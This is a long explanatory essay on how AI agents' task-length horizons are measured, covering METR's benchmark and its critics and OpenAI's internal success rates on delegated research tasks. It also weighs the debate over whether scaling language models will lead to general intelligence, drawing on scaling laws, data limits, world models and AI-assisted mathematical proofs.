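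The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, as the p^n formula assumes, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes. The measured 27 minutes suggests that the model fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, and also finishes some very long ones. METR saw the same thing with GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of finishing every two-hour task.

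The length of a task also depends on whether it can be split into independent parts. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

### Sixteen hours, give or take

The horizons have grown quickly. The first three rows of the table are estimates METR published with its enlarged task set. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026.

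| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide at the top because METR has too few hard tasks. Fitting a curve requires some tasks that the model usually fails, and only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more. Human timings are also weakest for the long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warns on its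 page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon, but it still depends on the tasks and the period. The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. With the old task set, METR had estimated 165 days for the period since 2023. METR built the new set by much the same principles, but switching to it shortened that estimate by about a fifth.

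On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. That falls between the two most recent figures from the old tasks, so there is no sign of a slowdown on work that a program can check.

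Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review story, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the bar marks a competent design and "useful" means one that METR would adopt. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

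Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may explain the difference. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability study, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

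### What is wrong with the measure

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos Preview result, Gary Marcus calls the 50% threshold arbitrary and low, and argues that a graph built on it does not address reliable performance "at all". Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replies that models still have plenty of room to improve if the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

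He is right that the horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. An employer who wanted Opus 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time should have given it half-hour tasks rather than five-hour ones. METR also publishes 80% horizons and says they have grown at a very similar rate, which weakens the objection as it applies to the trend. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives an absurd horizon of about seven seconds, which shows how unreliable the fitted curve is that far from the data. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, but nobody has measured it.

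Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in January 2026, argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers on contrived problems. METR had itself listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, they rarely limit resources, and they rarely punish mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. That goes too far, since a measure can overstate agents' abilities and still track their progress, but his criticism is a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's job.

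Measured time horizons may understate what agents can do on some tasks. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The programs were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Both tasks were extremely well specified, so an agent could tell at each stage whether its program worked.

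Two statistical studies from late 2026 tested the calculations behind METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, took METR's results for 26 models and estimated how hard each task is for AI from how often the models failed it. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that this holds fairly well overall, but that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

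Their replacement curve bends to follow the flat stretch, and it predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's curve did on all 12 measures they tried. The correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For current models, the worry is that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily among tasks longer than the present ones, which stop at about 30 hours. The statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore show progress in software skill well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

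ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how METR's estimates of human task times affect its results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may rest on a few people's attempts, and ignores failed attempts. Someone giving up after six hours suggests that the task is long, so counting such failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

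If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would understate the growth in horizons. This possible bias is untested because the data is not public.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of problems that mix mathematics and programming. It compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper recommends reading a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, because it depends on who supplied the human times, which tasks were included, and how many times each model tried them.

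### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released on November 18, 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish the work its own researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are real requests from people who wanted the result, so they are much better evidence about deployment than a test.

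The rate varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the others are specific tasks.

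| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The two lowest rates are both for building software, which agents are supposed to do best. METR's tasks are self-contained, but code inside a company has to fit a large system that other people are changing at the same time.

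*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier report published on September 6, explains how OpenAI estimates success. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR mostly measured human times. Leaving out uncertain cases could push the success rate either way, because work that nobody followed up may have failed or may have been too routine for anyone to remark on.

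In the September data, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report counts tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI revised its method between the two reports, so their rates are probably not comparable. OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because it is about capability and the success rate is closer to a measure of reliability.

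The rise from March to October may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI itself says, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). At the rates in the table, if researchers delegated 20 monitoring tasks and 80 inference-code tasks, agents would succeed at 36% of them. If researchers later delegated 60 monitoring tasks and 40 inference-code tasks, the success rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

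The September report gives some evidence of such a shift. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But the report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI has not published enough to show which effect is larger. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but it is less like real work.

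OpenAI's researchers, who can check results and discard bad ones, evidently find agents valuable at these success rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. OpenAI's researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

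### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the companies' figures with the forecasts. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. The Google number comes from a chart that, by Naam's account, Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend. Naam adjusted the OpenAI number upward from the company's data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

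Many forecasters estimate a new model's horizon on METR's scale from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Naam calculates that by this rule horizons should be roughly nine hours (33 times OpenAI's figure) and six hours (41 times Google's).

The largest gap is with *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In its fast version, by late 2026 agents finish software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they finish tasks that take more than a year. Naam estimates that the scenario's task lengths are more than a hundred times too long. The project's members had warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones, and the project has since updated its forecasts.

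The scenario's forecast was more accurate for METR's own tests. One reader in a 2025 forum thread, *tdko's Shortform*, took the scenario's curve to imply an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes that December, but Naam gives four hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026. If the reader interpreted the curve correctly, a model reached the forecast horizon only some months late.

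OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check on Naam. Take the middle of each range of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

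The October figure agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck, since Naam adjusted the data and this calculation does not. The calculation also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts assume. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. This supports Marcus's objection more strongly than METR's benchmark does, because the two thresholds may not rise together at work. However, a curve through two points is weak evidence, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks used to fit it. If agents fail some requests for reasons unrelated to length, the true figure could be quite different.

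The 33-fold figure compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation. The gap is 15-fold if the 16 minutes is compared instead with the four hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks. But Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October, so a like-for-like gap is probably larger than 15-fold.

Much of the 15-fold gap could come from differences in whose working time is being estimated. METR's testers start each task knowing nothing about the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that its times probably overstate what an expert would need. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 16-minute job there might take one of METR's testers as long as 2 hours 40 minutes, and the gap would shrink to 1.5-fold. Ten is the top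 of the estimate, though, and OpenAI does not say in its September report how expert a person it has in mind. OpenAI could measure the effect by timing some of its researchers and some outside programmers on the same sample of tasks that the researchers had delegated.

Unclear requests account for another part of the difference between tests and work. A METR task has complete instructions and a definite right answer, while a busy researcher may type half a sentence and leave the agent to guess the rest. A human assistant would sometimes fail on such a request too, or ask for clarification, so the agent's limitations don't explain all of its failures. Naam tries to adjust for this and reports that the conclusions hardly change.

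Researchers also choose what to delegate. Some hand over chores they are confident the agent can do, which raises the success rate. Others do quick jobs themselves, since explaining a five-minute task can take five minutes, and use the agent when they are stuck. The short tasks in the companies' data may therefore be unusually difficult, and an 80% horizon depends almost entirely on short tasks.

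## Whether scaling language models leads to general intelligence

OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Optimists expect bigger and better-trained models to close that gap. Sceptics think the method itself lacks something, so that enlarging it will bring better models but never general intelligence. Put together from several authors, their argument runs like this:

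1. Scaling laws, the formulas behind much of the industry's confidence, predict how well a model will predict text. They do not predict what it will be able to do.
2. Good training text is limited.
3. General intelligence needs some abilities that do not come from predicting text: learning on the job, learning from few examples, a dependable model of the physical world, and telling the true from the plausible.
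4. So scaling alone will not reach general intelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made most of the case for premises 1 and 2 in *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun rely mainly on premise 3. If premise 3 is true, the conclusion follows from it directly, however much text exists. Premises 1 and 2 are weaker because they remove a reason to expect scaling to succeed but don't show that it will fail.

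The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a definition that requires AI to do any economically valuable job as well as any human. That includes plumbing, so a system that only handles text doesn't meet it. The more usual definition covers only intellectual tasks, and it is much less clear whether scaling language models would lead to AI that meets that one.

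### What a scaling law predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

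In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls with training computation C along a power law, with C₀ a constant fitted to the data:

- L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. A model with a loss of 2 would improve to 1.78, and the probability it typically gives to the right token would rise from 13.5% to 16.8%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. The exponent varies with the kind of text, and later versions of the law add a minimum loss, because some parts of a text are unpredictable.

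Narayanan and Kapoor accept the regularity, which they call truly striking. But they argue that users care about new abilities and hardly at all about perplexity, and that no law connects the two. Larger models had gained new abilities up to 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no grounds for confidence that this would continue indefinitely.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now agrees with much of this. His November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the loss of the company's models on a fixed dataset and describes the abilities that appeared along the way. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports further figures from the post. The percentages in the table assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

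| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% | Unknown |

GPT-4 and the model behind the original ChatGPT differ by three percentage points, and nobody could have predicted GPT-4's abilities from those numbers. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

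Premise 1 is true, and a company that has bet heavily on scaling accepts it. But the absence of a law is no reason to expect new abilities to stop, either. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade to the model at 0.76, they began to produce groundbreaking answers. This is better evidence than a chart of benchmark scores, because the kind of test stayed the same while the model improved. However, OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training at the same time, so it isn't a clean experiment.

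Perplexity also misses a great deal. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki's post lists several weaknesses, including that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came from what developers did after pretraining. People who said then that pretraining was stalling were roughly right about OpenAI, although its models still got much better.

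Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as the first good confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining still works. The figures come from one company and were measured on its own code, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of text.

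Outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from scale. By Kaplan's exponent, lowering the loss by 0.156 from 0.90 would take about 45 times the computation. If the exponent for code were 0.1, it would take about seven times. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI helping to build AI.

### How much text is left

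Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that by 2024 companies were already using all the readily available text. They considered YouTube, the most obvious large source left, which holds about 150 billion minutes of video. Continuous speech at 150 words a minute would produce about 30 trillion tokens of transcripts, twice the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. But much of YouTube is music, game footage and still images, so they estimated that the transcripts would actually contain far fewer than 15 trillion. They expected the removal of duplicates and poor material to cut that by at least another factor of ten.

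They argued that companies can always find more text at a rising price, especially now that copyright holders want payment, but will at some point decide the next batch isn't worth it. They did not predict when the text would run out. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s and processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s for similar reasons, and neither change was foreseeable from the earlier trend. They wrote that language models might have "a couple of orders of magnitude" of scaling left, or none.

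Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that models could write their own training data. Developers used synthetic data to fill particular gaps, such as mathematics or less common languages, rather than to increase the total amount of data. The main exception was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used a lot of computation to choose good moves, then trained its network to find such moves quickly, and the improved network played better games in the next round. This works because the rules of Go determine who has won. They expected the method to work in few other fields, though they named programming as one where it might.

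In fields with checkable problems, such as programming and mathematics, reinforcement learning uses the model's own successful attempts as training material, so the limit becomes the number of good problems and the amount of computing. This answers premise 2 only for tasks with a reliable checker. Text is still scarce for everything else, and as the blogger Scott Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding ways past data limits. They have managed it so far, and OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining shows that the data limit was further away than a reader of the 2024 essay might have feared.

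### Abilities that text may not teach

Marcus began his campaign in 2022 with two essays, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* and *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He argued that even with more data, language models would keep inventing facts and struggling with reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation, and so would never be reliable enough. In late 2025, he declared himself vindicated in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, after prominent researchers voiced similar doubts at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference. He wants AI to borrow from human cognition by reasoning explicitly with symbols, modelling the world, and understanding cause and effect.

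The clearest gap is learning on the job, because a released model's weights stay frozen. The usual remedy is for an agent to write notes on what went wrong and read them before the next task. Notes work well for lessons that can be stated briefly, such as "this supplier's invoices put the tax on a separate line", but less well for the judgement a bookkeeper builds up over several years without writing it down.

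Learning from few examples is harder to assess, because language models partly do it. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, though it lost the skill when the input changed. Machines need far more practice to learn a physical skill. The Transformer writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while the driverless cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. LeCun made the same comparison two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him mocking a "superintelligence" that still cannot drive anywhere a person can, something most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. Other users replied that the 17-year-old had trained for 17 years, and that driverless cars already carry paying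 passengers.

Both replies are fair, but the first supports LeCun's argument more than it weakens it. Seventeen years of walking around and dropping things prepared the teenager for driving without anyone planning it, and machines don't yet transfer general experience to a new task in that way. Needing so much data matters less for a job as common as driving, because a company can afford to collect 200 million miles, but it matters a lot for jobs that few people do or that change every year.

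LeCun thinks language models learn so slowly because they predict raw data word by word, including details that nobody could foresee. Video generators do the same pixel by pixel, down to the exact flutter of leaves on a tree. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract summary that leaves out the unpredictable details, and learns to predict the next summary from the current one. In LeCun's plan, another part of the system would use these predictions to choose between actions before trying them, then act and observe the results. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen.

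LeCun has been pushing for such designs for decades, and has raised over $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company to build them. World models in the looser sense, including interactive video generators such as Google's Genie 3, are already being sold or demonstrated. But an AI agent can spend only a few minutes in a Genie world and can't do much there. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and GPT-2 came out in 2019. General-purpose world models also need data that is scarcer than text, such as first-person video of people doing chores.

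A language model may build some kind of world model without anyone designing one. In 2022 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the state of the board, and it used this to choose moves. A later study trained similar networks to give turn-by-turn directions in New York City. Their directions were almost perfect, but their internal map of the city contained many impossible routes. A model like that could do well for months and then fail badly when roadworks forced it off the usual streets. This is more worrying than a low average score because tests on ordinary journeys would not reveal it.

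Marcus's preferred remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins a neural network to a program that follows explicit rules. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model of the kind that now controls many robots. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never finished. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

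The result fits the claim that neural networks generalise poorly. But a planner works well on a puzzle with a few fixed rules, and in a cluttered kitchen somebody would first have to write the rules. The result is also weaker evidence about agents, which can write and run a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that does this is already a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends, though the symbolic part is ordinary software and the language model decides when to use it.

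Brooks complained that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer. That fits the chatbots of 2023 better than today's models, which are right much more often in fields where a program could check their answers during training. Agents in the Princeton reliability study were still badly overconfident in customer service, so models have not learned to tell in general when they are wrong.

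Premise 3 therefore holds, with some exceptions, for pretraining alone. The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence on whether it holds for a pretrained model with further training, tools and memory.

### The proofs as evidence

In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart. Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. The solution to the Navier-Stokes problem followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". On October 6 the company also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Levent Alpöge announced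 the Riemann proof he had found with Claude 45 days later.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

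These results test the claim, often made alongside premise 3, that language models can recombine what people have written but cannot come up with anything new. Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind to found the neurosymbolic company Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a dense net that will always have small holes, however tightly it is woven. In a related argument, Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* suggests that a system trained on nineteenth-century measurements of electricity and magnetism might have predicted every one of them, but would not have replaced the patchwork of laws with James Clerk Maxwell's four equations, which implied that radio waves exist.

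The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it worked quite differently. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. An older proof of an easier version of the hypothesis relies on how many times a function equals zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and suggested a chain length of about √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge writes that this suggestion will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

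It is hard to call the proof mere recombination, unless that word also covers most of what mathematicians do. Mathematicians will need months to find out whether it contains a simplifying idea on the scale of Maxwell's. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date, so confident statements about what these systems cannot do deserve some caution.

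Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but gives several reasons why it doesn't show that general intelligence has arrived. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. He and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds, if not thousands, of people. Medicine and business have nothing like it, and few fields allow anyone to check an answer so completely. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which he says did not generalise to much else.

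He is right that a system needing a brilliant guide is not a general intelligence, but the guidance looks less decisive across the year's results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies, but also that a 16-year-old solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline on her laptop. At OpenAI, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single chat thread. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because that machine played only chess, while Claude models also write software and work through people's emails and receipts, though not yet dependably.

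Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, because it explains why the same year brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and agents that mishandled household bills. But checkable work includes more than mathematics. Much of AI research consists of changing a training method and measuring whether the loss goes down, which a computer can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. If he is right, the proofs matter most because they suggest the missing abilities may arrive sooner.

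Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a bolder conclusion in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, arguing that models are now intelligent enough for nearly every field, and that what they lack elsewhere is specialised knowledge, context and know-how. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, in which agents do worst on code that must fit into a large company system. But people mostly acquire context and know-how by doing a job. If that is what the models lack, Wang's claim is a more optimistic version of premise 3.

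### Whether anyone relies on scaling alone

When Marcus began his campaign against the idea that scaling is enough, the idea was popular. The slogan "Scale is all you need" appeared on T-shirts, and he recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared scaling laws to laws of the universe. Four years later it is hard to find a company that relies on scale alone. Leading systems in 2026 combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, tools, memory and often a separate program that checks their output.

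AI companies are also looking beyond scaling. Today's language models are built on a network design called the transformer. Altman said in 2026 that he would bet on finding another design that improves on the transformer as much as it improved on its predecessors. Marcus treats the remark as a major retreat. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

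The sceptical conclusion is therefore probably true as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence, and the heads of the leading companies now express similar doubts in hedged terms. But nobody relies on scaling alone any more, so the conclusion supports a prediction about the future only if we also assume that the missing ideas will take a long time to find.

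The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is a useful test of the extra premise that a new idea would take a long time to arrive. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, as the sceptics expected. Companies then found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models much better, and progress continued with hardly a pause. Someone who said in 2023 that language models needed a new idea would have been right, but badly wrong to expect a long wait.

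Scott Alexander generalises this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post that grants the sceptics their main point. Suppose general intelligence does need a breakthrough as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years should be expected to last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than s further years is:

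- P(wait > s) = t / (t + s)

With t = 9, there is a 50% chance that the next breakthrough takes more than nine years and a 25% chance that it comes within three. If general intelligence needs a breakthrough as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, then t = 16 and there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years. He notes that people who expect language models alone to reach general intelligence have similar dates in mind.

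Alexander considers two objections. New ideas might get harder to find, but the number of researchers keeps growing, and AI systems will soon add to that number. A new idea could also take years to develop, as the transformer did between its introduction in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander answers that most of those years went into building up computing power, which now exists.

His formula is a way of guessing when one knows nothing, and it contains no information about AI. Its answer depends on which breakthrough he counts from. Counting from chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, which is on his own list, would give a much shorter wait. The formula also estimates when a breakthrough as large as the transformer will arrive, which need not be the breakthrough that general intelligence requires. If two are needed, the waits add up. He is less persuasive when he predicts that the labs would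 need only a few months to try their existing ideas if scaling ever stalled, since LeCun's ideas have been around for a long time and world models are still where language models were in 2019.

Even so, the argument is enough to weaken the inference from "scaling alone won't work" to "general intelligence is far off". A 25% chance within five years falls well short of a prediction, but it is too high to be reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point from the other side in 2024, when they wrote that AI researchers had always been terrible at predicting how far the current approach would go and when the next would arrive. That poor record is a reason to doubt sceptics' forecasts as much as enthusiasts'.

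### Models that are good enough

A buyer who wants an agent to handle invoices may not care whether scaling leads to general intelligence. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) compares language models with airliners. Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s as something of a sideline to its planned supersonic airliner, because aircraft had been getting faster for years and people expected this to continue. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the Atlantic crossing time was not worth the cost and noise.

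Raffel suspects that language models may go the same way. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models rises about fivefold a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends held for three years, the largest training runs would cost 125 times as much as now, and matching today's best model would take about a twenty-third of the computation. At some point most customers would prefer the cheaper model, because few people need a system that can settle conjectures for tasks such as finding a recipe.

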